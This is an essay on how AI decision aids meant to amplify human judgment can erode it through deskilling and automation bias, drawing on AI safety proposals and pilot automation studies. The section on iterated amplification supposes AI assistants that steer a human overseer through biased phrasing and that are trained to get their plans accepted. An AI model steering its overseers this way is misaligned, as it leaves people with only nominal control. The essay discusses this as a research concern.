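# Dependence and deskilling: how AI that supports human judgment can come to replace it

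## What does it mean to amplify human judgment, and what does that require of people?

In AI safety, *amplification* means using AI to help people reason and decide better while the decision stays with them. The usual alternative is *value specification*, which means stating the goals an AI system should pursue on its own or training them into it. Supporters of amplification hope that better-informed people could manage the arrival of very capable machines without first writing down everything they care about. This requires someone to understand the AI's advice well enough to reject it. If years of good advice erode that understanding, people may become unable to use the decision-making authority they still have.

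Most of what follows uses one example. A town official decides permit applications, such as those for a workshop by the river, an extra storey or a café that wants to open late. An AI adviser reads the file, checks the rules, summarises the neighbours' objections and recommends a decision, which she then signs or changes. The adviser is a *decision aid*, a system that informs, recommends or drafts while a person formally decides.

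### Why not write the values down?

If the town wanted the machine to decide permits by itself, someone would have to define a good decision. The number of permits processed per week is easy to measure, but a system could maximise it by approving everything. Minimising lost appeals would favour people who can afford a lawyer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) explains that many real tasks have complex or hard-to-specify objectives, and that training a system on an easier substitute can produce poor performance or misaligned behaviour. People can instead demonstrate or judge good performance, but only while the task is simple enough for them to evaluate directly.

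Better measurement would not solve the whole problem, because the same act can be good or bad depending on its setting. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (Armstrong, 2018) gives the example of killing a pigeon, which matters a great deal if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon and much less if it lives in a city with too many pigeons. Armstrong adds that human preferences are underdefined, contradictory and open to manipulation. A person may endorse friendship without describing it closely enough for a machine to tell it from an empty ritual.

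The official likewise probably could not write a rule for when a building is out of keeping with its street, though she recognizes such a building when she sees it. Amplification doesn't require her to write the rule, because she judges each case herself, with the adviser supplying the reading time and memory she lacks.

### From symbiosis to tool AI

The idea of using computers to strengthen human thinking goes back at least to 1960. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses, choose criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. In one case he spent several hours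 putting six experimental results into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. (He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.)

Licklider counted plotting graphs as overhead, but it may also have been part of how he learned to read them. Much of the dispute about lost skill is over how often routine work teaches people in this way.

He also left people to handle the very improbable situations for which the computer had no routine. He had already seen partnerships go wrong in some large computer-centred systems, where "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped", doing mainly what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He thought machines might in time outdo the brain at most of its work, and guessed that there would be 15 years of useful symbiosis before then, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

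Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute, made comprehension part of the goal of augmentation. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) set out a framework for using technology to help a person grasp complex situations and solve problems. The version he published as *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defines augmentation as increasing someone's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension that suits their needs, and derive solutions. An adviser that gave correct answers to the official but left her understanding less about her town would fit that definition badly.

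Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the same line of thought into the AI safety debate with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute was a nonprofit that hoped to build a "Friendly" AI around a carefully designed utility function, a numerical score of outcomes for the machine to maximise. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, in a passage that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces.

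In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in practically all software. He expected a general AI in tool mode to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, since nothing in its instructions would give it a reason to trick the user.

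Readers of the essay doubted that AI tools would remain tools rather than become agents. One, a systems administrator, described how this happens in ordinary work, where someone writes a script to answer a question and, once its answers prove reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had anticipated the argument that people would race to build agents. He answered that such a race calls for security measures against reckless builders, who would be unlikely to wait for a theory of friendly goals anyway.

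Another reader raised an objection that bears more directly on human judgment. Driving directions are easy to check, but a user might follow a large, complicated plan without really understanding the reasons for it. The reader expected most of the benefit of advanced AI to come from such plans, and thought a user could do enormous harm by following one. This seems to be the harder problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because the user's freedom to discard the output protects people only if the user can tell when to discard it.

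### A person in every round

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that moved the human into the training process. Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) summarises it as a way to align machine-learning systems with "complex and fuzzy values". "Amplification" has a narrower technical meaning in this scheme. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it as the procedure in which a human *H* answers a question with access to a model *M*.

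The scheme starts with a simple assistant, $A_0$. The human works on a question with many copies of it, giving each copy a piece and combining the answers. The developers then train a new and faster model to imitate that whole team, a step they call distillation. The new model becomes the assistant for the next round:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

In the permit office, one copy of the assistant might check zoning, another flood risk and another the objections, and the official would weigh their answers. Distillation then produces a model that can handle an ordinary permit in one go, and she can use several copies of it to work on a plan for the whole district. The hope is that if each assistant is trustworthy on its own piece and she combines the pieces well, the next assistant will be trustworthy on a larger task. Nobody has to state the goal in full, because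 she applies her judgment again in every round.

Christiano and colleagues reported that the method could efficiently learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments without an external reward function. This is evidence about the training procedure, but little evidence about whether a person can keep doing their part, and Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to use feedback from actual humans. Hubinger notes that the amplification step need not always use an actual human. A scheme like this can therefore serve both to make people better at reasoning and to produce an AI system that is safe to use, and these two purposes are easy to confuse.

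Armstrong doubts that the person in the loop would still matter by the late rounds. By then the human is like a king who sees the kingdom only through his ministers. The problems are too large for him to think through alone, so he relies on the assistants' summaries and forecasts, and their phrasing can push him towards any choice. A bias shared by the assistants is enough to cause this, even if they don't lie or collude. Armstrong also describes how training could make it worse. If the human stops the search at the first plan he likes, distillation favours models that reach an acceptable-looking plan fastest, and after a few more rounds those models may be very good at getting their plans accepted.

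One reader replied that Christiano's scheme has a defence, which is to train every assistant to be helpful and keep its user in control. That may be easier to learn than a full set of human values, and small errors may do less harm, though the reader allowed that this might prove illusory. The exchange is mostly about whether the assistants would manipulate the person, but people can lose skills without being manipulated. An official with a perfectly honest adviser could still forget how to read a site plan.

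### Forethought's sketches

The most concrete recent version of the strategy is *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. It proposes tools for checking what is trustworthy, making personal decisions, understanding the strategic situation, coordinating in groups, and sharing sensitive information safely. Some would flag persuasive but misleading sentences, and others would make a good forecast as easy to get as a web search.

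"Deep briefing" is the one closest to the permit office. In Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), the system would ask what the decision is and what matters to the user, read the relevant files, look for precedents, work out who cares and why, generate options, and test them for weak points. It would then write a brief that marks its confidence on each point. The user could expand any part or re-run the analysis with different assumptions. A companion idea, "reflection scaffolding", is a Socratic coach that leaves most of the talking to the user. Another, "guardian angels", would warn people who are about to do something they may regret.

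In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought says the ideal is often to inform people properly rather than to outsource their decisions entirely. It warns that outsourcing, if taken too far, risks the gradual disempowerment of humanity. It calls closely related tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels".

In its feasibility discussion, Forethought accepts that early briefing systems need only moderate reliability on some kinds of analysis, because humans will still be there "to sanity check". Safety therefore depends partly on the reader's competence. A companion essay lists the danger of "epistemic dependence", in which people who outsource their thinking lose the ability to think critically for themselves. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) had already argued that if AI systems make all the decisions that matter for a person's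 power, that person has less incentive to hold sensible beliefs.

### What is left for the person to do

In all these proposals the machine takes over much of the work, but the official still has to set the question. An adviser that checks whether a workshop meets the noise limit will not help if the real issue is the flood plain. She also has to judge the advice and notice when to refuse it, or when to do without it because the case is unlike anything the adviser handles well.

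When she acts on the adviser's recommendation about a garage, she is showing *reliance*, which means acting on a tool's output in a given case and is often sensible. When she lets the adviser keep track of earlier permits so that she doesn't have to remember them, she is using *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to something outside one's head, as people do with shopping lists. But she also needs *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening now and what it could lead to. Three new driveways on one slope may send next winter's rain into the school, and she might not see that if she knows each file only as a recommendation.

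Now suppose the adviser breaks down for a month. The quality of her decisions that month is her *unaided performance*, meaning how well she does the task without the tool. If she can't do the job acceptably without it, that is *dependence*. If she could do it five years ago but can't now, the cause may be *deskilling*, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. Her colleague joined last year and has never decided a file alone. His trouble is more likely *failure to form skill*, which means never acquiring a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. A refresher course may help her but not him, because he never learned the skill.

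*Automation bias* is following a tool's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The official shows it if she overlooks a missing fire exit because the adviser's summary left it out. She may still be able to spot a missing exit, but she had stopped looking. Whether she would suspect a weakness in herself depends on her *calibration*, which is how closely her confidence matches her accuracy. An official who is 90 per cent sure of her decisions but right 60 per cent of the time will not ask for help soon enough.

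*Nominal control*, at the far end, is formal authority to decide without the understanding needed to decide differently. She still signs every permit, but she could not have reached any other decision on her own. If the office drifted into this, the town has undergone *quiet substitution*, in which the tool becomes the effective decision-maker without anyone having chosen that.

### The worry as an argument

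Put in order, the concern runs like this:

1. Amplification is safe only if human judgment is informed and makes a difference to what happens.
2. Practice maintains judgment.
3. Assistance removes practice.
4. The loss is hard to notice.
5. So control can become nominal.

The conclusion is only that AI that supports human judgment can come to replace it. How often and how quickly this happens depends on how strongly each premise holds for a given job and tool, and each premise can be tested.

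Researchers can test whether informed judgment makes a difference by planting errors in the adviser's recommendations, then checking whether officials who understand the files catch them and whether catching them changes what gets built. Some people think a reliable enough adviser makes the official's skill unnecessary. Researchers can also test whether practice maintains judgment by measuring officials' unaided performance before and after a long period without practice. Whether assistance removes practice will depend on the tool's design. An adviser that asks for the official's view before showing its own leaves her more to do than one that opens with a recommendation, and a tool that handles the easy files might even give her more time for the hard ones. To find out whether officials notice a loss of skill, researchers can ask them to estimate their own ability and then test it.

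Nominal control is harder to measure. An official who overrules her adviser once a year may have stopped thinking, or she may have an excellent adviser. We can tell which by looking at how she does on the cases where the adviser is wrong.

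## How does help turn into substitution?

The problem is older than modern AI. By the early 1980s, engineers had automated much of the routine running of chemical plants and power stations and left a human operator in the control room to step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this arrangement takes away the routine work that prepares operators to step in.

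An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may be a beginner again. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought understanding also depends on practice, because people recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

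Checking the machine is hard too. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. He can't redo its calculations as fast as it makes them, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If his judgment wasn't good enough to run the plant, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the result. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

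Her paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it mostly concerns people who must act within seconds or minutes. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had time. A permit official usually has days to think and can call the fire brigade, so part of the argument doesn't apply to this job. But the official still needs knowledge that comes from practice and feedback.

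### Five processes that look alike

Suppose the official approves a workshop whose delivery lorries will have to turn across a school entrance. The site plan shows the problem, but the adviser did not flag it. Her mistake could have several causes. She may have lost the ability to read site plans. If her junior colleague had signed the permit instead, he might never have learned to read them. She may read plans well but not have known that the school had moved its gate, or she may have trusted the adviser and never opened the plan. She may also have felt sure that she would notice anything serious, as she would have five years ago. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, likewise treat losing track of events, deferring to the tool and losing competence as separate problems.

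Lack of use causes deskilling, which psychologists usually study as "skill decay". Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled results from 53 articles in which people learned a task, stopped doing it, and took another test later. They expressed the loss in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{later}} - M_{\text{trained}}}{S}$$

Here $M_{\text{trained}}$ is the average score straight after training, $M_{\text{later}}$ is the average after the gap, and $S$ is the spread of scores within the groups. The loss was larger for cognitive tasks ($d = -1.15$) than for physical ones ($-0.75$), and larger when the test measured accuracy ($-1.00$) than when it measured speed ($-0.32$). If scores follow a bell curve, a $d$ of $-1.15$ means that the average person after the gap scores higher than only about an eighth of the newly trained group.

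That looks bad for permit decisions, which are cognitive and depend on accuracy. But 88 per cent of the data points came from laboratory studies, about half covered gaps of a week or less, and only three covered gaps of more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 effect sizes, estimates that people lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Its figures are for procedural skills with a physical component, so they are only a rough guide to how fast someone forgets how to read a site plan.

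The official also still reads part of every file, while these studies mostly concern people who had stopped doing the task. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which practice beyond basic competence slowed the loss of skill, though few of the studies they analysed recorded such practice. An official who made decisions unaided for twenty years may therefore keep her skill longer than a recent trainee.

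Her junior colleague has no such skill to lose, but he starts failing to form it on his first day with the tool. A before-and-after test would miss this because his score wouldn't drop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people may never develop the foundations they need to become experts at tasks they use AI agents for. Bainbridge had similarly suspected that an operator may not learn much about the plant if a screen presents information so well that he doesn't have to think about it. An office could take years to notice the problem, because senior staff can cover for junior ones until they retire.

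People can lose situation awareness much faster, because they are no longer following events. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, studied this with thirty university students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a computer screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students worked in ten-minute trials under different levels of automation. In some trials the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked questions to test whether the students had noticed what was happening, understood it and could predict what would come next. In others they switched the automation off for a minute at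 a time.

Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which also used induced failures, found that people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the task. One laboratory session is too short for people to forget a skill, so they had probably lost track of what was happening or needed a moment to switch from watching to acting.

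Tasks like this are very different from real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of studies in realistic process-control simulators, write that human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in those settings. The laboratory results are better evidence that the process exists than of how strong it would be in a permit office.

Automation bias can occur without any loss of skill. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions did not prevent it. The review also found that people become complacent about a tool when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for the official on most days.

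The bias can set in once a tool has been right often enough for people to trust it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people work repeatedly with an aid that functioned correctly, then examined its first failure, when it gave either wrong advice or none.

The evidence seems weakest for the claim that people stay confident as their skill declines. The likely cause is a lack of feedback. An official who decides alone learns from appeals and complaints which of her judgments were poor. Once an AI adviser shapes every decision, she can learn little about her own ability from a good result. Her confidence may then stay the same while her skill declines, and the gap can grow for years until something tests her. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research from several professions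 and report that people struggle to judge the limits of their own knowledge, so they may choose badly between deciding for themselves and delegating to AI. This finding makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that people overlook a decline in their own skill.

The permit office would need a different test and a different remedy for each process:

| Process | How it would show in a test | What might help |
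|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | She scores lower on files without the adviser than she did some years ago | Regular practice on whole files |
| Failure to form skill | Her colleague scores lower without the adviser than earlier recruits did at the same point in their careers | Teaching, with files he decides himself and feedback on each |
| Loss of situation awareness | She can't say what is going on in the district or what will follow from it, though she handles a file well once she has the background | Time to catch up before she takes over |
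| Automation bias | She misses an error when the adviser's recommendation contains it, but spots the same problem in a file without a recommendation | A change in how and when the advice appears, and fewer competing tasks |
| Confidence that outlasts competence | She predicts a much higher unaided score than she gets | Seeing her own results |

A remedy aimed at the wrong problem may not help. A refresher course could restore the official's skill at reading site plans, but she might still trust the adviser too much to open them. Remedies can also work against each other. Ahmed and colleagues describe how detailed explanations, which developers add to make an AI system more transparent, can overload people and reinforce automation bias.

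### From checking a draft to signing a list

Kaber and Endsley divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They described ten levels, from manual control to full automation, by assigning each part to the person, the computer or both. The permit office can move from help to substitution in four stages, each of which may seem reasonable at the time.

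At first, the official writes her own decision and the adviser checks the draft. She still reads the file, weighs the objections and decides before she finds out what she missed. Bainbridge thought knowledge depends on use and feedback. The official gets both, so her judgment may even improve. The main risk is that she stops checking dates and distances because she expects the adviser to catch any mistakes.

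Then a backlog builds, and the office has the adviser recommend first. She works faster because she starts from an answer. But Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Bainbridge had already complained that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". At this point a new recruit may stop learning to decide, since every file he opens already contains an answer.

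After a year the official agrees with the adviser on nearly every file, so the office makes the adviser's recommendation the default. A permit now goes out after five days unless she stops it. Her job is now to look for exceptions, and she has little reason to open a file that looks ordinary. Most of what she knows about the district now comes from files that the adviser has marked as unusual. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. That research concerned visual attention, so the half-hour limit may not apply to paperwork, but it may also be hard to stay alert for rare problems in files.

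In the end the official signs off a list every Friday. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. A classic way to keep plant operators attentive was to make them fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The official may likewise sign the list without noticing what is on it. This is quiet substitution, because nobody in the office decided that the adviser should run the permit system.

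The permit office could have used an adviser that drafts letters and books inspections while the official decides. Kaber and Endsley tested a similar division of work. Their students dealt with more boxes when the computer only helped carry out the students' own plans than when it also helped make the plans. They let the most boxes slip through when they had no automation.

### Better results from a weaker reviewer

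The permit statistics may not show that the official is getting worse at catching errors. Suppose she makes 1,000 decisions and never overrides a correct recommendation. The adviser gets 50 wrong and she corrects 60 per cent of those, or 30. That leaves 20 errors, so 98.0 per cent of decisions are right. A few years later, a better adviser gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong. The official is out of practice and corrects 10 per cent of those, or 2. That leaves 18 errors, so 98.2 per cent of decisions are right.

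In general, if the adviser makes $e$ errors in $N$ decisions and she catches a share $c$ of them, then

$$\text{share of decisions right} = 1 - \frac{e(1-c)}{N}$$

A fall in $e$ can therefore hide a fall in $c$. It helps to add the two combinations that the town's records don't contain:

| | Adviser's errors | Share she catches | Errors she corrects | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old adviser, practised official | 50 | 60% | 30 | 98.0% |
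| Better adviser, less practised official | 20 | 10% | 2 | 98.2% |
| Better adviser, practised official | 20 | 60% | 12 | 99.2% |
| Old adviser, less practised official | 50 | 10% | 5 | 95.5% |

The town's accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points, but it would have risen by 1.2 if the official had kept her skill. If the adviser went through a bad period and made 50 errors again, accuracy would fall to 95.5 per cent. Neither problem shows in the yearly figures, because the better adviser would match the old accuracy of 98.0 per cent even if the official caught none of its errors.

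Counting her corrections helps only a little. They fall from 30 to 2, but the adviser's improvement alone would have reduced them to 12. The office can't know how many corrections to expect unless someone independently checks how often the adviser is wrong. Gan and Gan, who also model why an organization might let such skill decline, note that a single measurement taken while the person is using the tool cannot show whether they are learning less from the work.

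The assumption about mistaken overrides favours the practised official. If she had also overturned 30 correct recommendations, her net contribution would have been zero, and the town would have lost nothing when she stopped intervening. To find out, the office would have to test her directly. It could add 50 known errors to the recommendations she reviews, along with some sound recommendations that look doubtful. In this example, she would once have caught about 30 of the errors and would now catch about 5. The sound recommendations would show how often she overrides the adviser when it is right.

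## What did cockpit automation do to pilots' skills?

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them much as the permit office would need to test its official. They put a pilot in a simulator, switch off the automation or introduce a fault, and record what the pilot does.

An airliner's autopilot moves the controls, and its autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director works out which control movements are needed and shows them on a display, so a pilot flying by hand can follow them. The crew enter the route before departure, and the flight management computer then does most of the navigation, tracking the aircraft's position and steering it from each point to the next. An alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies failures and recommends what to do about many of them.

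Pilots can still practise in two ways. Many airlines let them turn systems off occasionally, and standard procedure has them follow the computer's work, for example by making their own rough calculation when it picks a new point to start descending. The simulator studies test whether this is enough to maintain their skills.

### Hand-flying and the thinking behind it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A co-pilot working with the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

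The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet when the pilots flew arrivals by hand, they left their assigned course only once in 96 attempts. They were worse at holding speed, especially during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In 14 of 64 cases during this manoeuvre, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed.

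The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them navigate by radio beacons, which none of them had been practising. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune the equipment and fly to the beacon. But four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers were recording. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

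Casner and colleagues also disabled the alerting system without telling the pilots and introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the sixteen pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Strayed, or came close to a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
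| All speed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but they often didn't respond well. All five who failed to check another altimeter then missed their altitude. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times when the speed readings were wrong. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

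Every two minutes or so, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, and 5 per cent when it wasn't. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors ($r = 0.56$) and had more stall warnings ($r = 0.76$). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they use the time that automation frees to follow the flight, and lose them if they don't. That is plausible, but the study had only sixteen pilots, and an inattentive pilot might make more errors on the day without having lost any skill.

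The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it couldn't measure how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues compare their results with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. Hand-eye skills survived well, while memory for procedures and awareness of position declined significantly. That experiment measured decline directly, but in pilots who had stopped flying altogether.

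### Recent practice against a long career

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. Cloud hid the runway at the bottom of the approach, so they had to climb away. Although all of them had just passed their annual licence check, an examiner rated 22 per cent as tolerable but notably weak.

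Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variability of speed was $r = -0.44$, so recent practice accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation ($r^2 \approx 0.19$).

Ebbatson tested recent practice against more than seventy measures of performance and found twelve statistically significant results, where chance alone would produce about four. In all twelve, recent practice was associated with finer control, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The same analysis of career hours on less automated aircraft gave six significant results, none of which concerned how closely the aircraft kept to its path.

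Skill might also have affected practice, because pilots have some choice about when to fly by hand, and better ones may do it more often. Comparing short-haul with long-haul pilots reduces this problem, because their schedules mostly determine how often they land. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 such pilots, nearly all picked at random. The long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the past month. The short-haul first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. When the autopilot failed on approach, 7 of the 27 captains went outside the limits used in licensing tests, compared with 2 of the 30 first officers.

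The captains were also twenty years older on average, flew a much larger aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions more on decisions than on handling. *Flying the Needles* (2016) does more to separate these explanations. It reports on 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups, covering captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of how accurately they flew an approach by hand, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or time since flight school.

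This is good evidence that hand-flying skill fades without practice, but weaker evidence that automation causes the decline. Long-haul pilots would make few landings even without autopilot because their flights are long, though automation reduces their practice further.

These results also seem to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying largely intact. Part of the difference is probably that Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, while the later studies measured small deviations. A pilot rusty enough to show small deviations could still be safe by Casner and colleagues' measure. They also thought hand-flying would benefit from more practice.

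In Ebbatson's sample, 77 per cent of pilots said that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse, so most were aware of the decline, though they may have underestimated it. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) reports that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen also found that pilots rated their own skills higher than their performance justified.

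### Two accidents, and several causes

Faulty speed readings, like those in the third test by Casner and colleagues, also set off the crash of Air France 447. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when it went down in the Atlantic, killing everyone aboard. Ice crystals had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was resting. The displayed speeds were wrong for about a minute at most, but in that time the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed beyond what it could sustain. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer gave enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and the crew never carried out a recovery.

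Much of what the investigators found is consistent with the co-pilots never having learned the skills they needed, although people often cite the crash as an example of deskilling. The co-pilots had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, during basic training and in one or two early simulator sessions. Some of that knowledge may also have faded, because pilots almost never meet a stall, yet the safety rules assumed they would still recognise one.

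The crew also lost situation awareness. They noticed straight away that the speed readings had gone, but probably never realised that this was the only problem. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling fast and his two colleagues couldn't explain why. He had not seen what had happened and could not work it out in time.

The cockpit's design made things worse. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director's guidance disappeared and came back, at times indicating a climb. The stall warning cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again. Other crews had also dismissed stall warnings as false, and the investigators thought another crew could fail to react to the first warning, as this one had.

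The crash of Asiana Flight 214 began with a mistake in using the automation. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 came in too low at San Francisco and hit a seawall, killing three of the 307 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, failed to monitor their speed adequately, and then been late to abandon the landing. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director, and Boeing's inadequate documentation of them, as a contributing factor.

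The mismanaged descent may point to weak flying skill, but even an excellent pilot can let the speed fall too far if he thinks the autothrottle is holding it. A clearer system might have shown the pilot that the autothrottle wasn't doing so. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB said the pilots' certification and qualifications "were not factors in the accident". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution quotes Hart, who chaired the board, as saying that the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand".

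Neither accident by itself is good evidence of deskilling, because several things went wrong at once in each, and investigators can seldom know how well a crew would have flown ten years earlier.

### Encouraging practice without counting it

US authorities had reasons beyond single accidents to worry that pilots were getting too little practice at manual flying. Gan and Gan recount that in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert citing an increase in manual handling errors. The alert encouraged airlines to include manual flight in both training and ordinary operations, because continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

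A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand. It therefore lacked a figure it needed, since recent hand-flying had predicted performance in Ebbatson's study. US rules require a minimum number of recent take-offs and landings, but that number doesn't show how much of each flight the pilot flew by hand.

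Pilots also have reasons not to practise. Some of those Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22" in which turning the automation off risked an error and leaving it on let their skills decay. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade-press report, suggests that this has continued. Pilots said they avoided flying by hand because they did not want to trigger alerts in flight-data monitoring systems. The report also cites an analysis at one large airline, where 30 per cent of pilots used the rudder excessively after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. Survey answers and one airline's data are weaker evidence than the simulator tests. Still, encouraging pilots to practise may not be enough if their airline's monitoring makes practice feel risky.

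### Didn't flying become safer?

Someone could object that airlines have a remarkable safety record, and that more aircraft would have crashed if automation had damaged pilots' skills in a way that mattered. When the NTSB announced its findings on Asiana 214 in 2014, that was the only fatal crash of a passenger airline in the United States in the previous five years, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

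The objection is a good answer to the claim that automation made flying more dangerous overall. An airline that removed its autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would probably cause more accidents than it prevented. The FAA and the working group wanted pilots to practise within a system that stayed mostly automated, and neither suggested removing autopilots.

But a good safety record does not show that pilots kept their skills, just as the town's accuracy figures did not show that the official had kept hers. Crashes also have many causes, so we can't tell from a low crash rate how much automation contributed to it. Researchers can only find out whether pilots can take over from the automation by making them do it, and the results are mixed even among experienced professionals.

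### From the cockpit to the permit office

Almost all of the official's job is the kind of work that Casner's pilots had the most trouble with. She has to keep track of what has been built, notice what is missing from a file and work out what will follow. Her job has no real counterpart to the hand-eye skills, which the pilots retained best.

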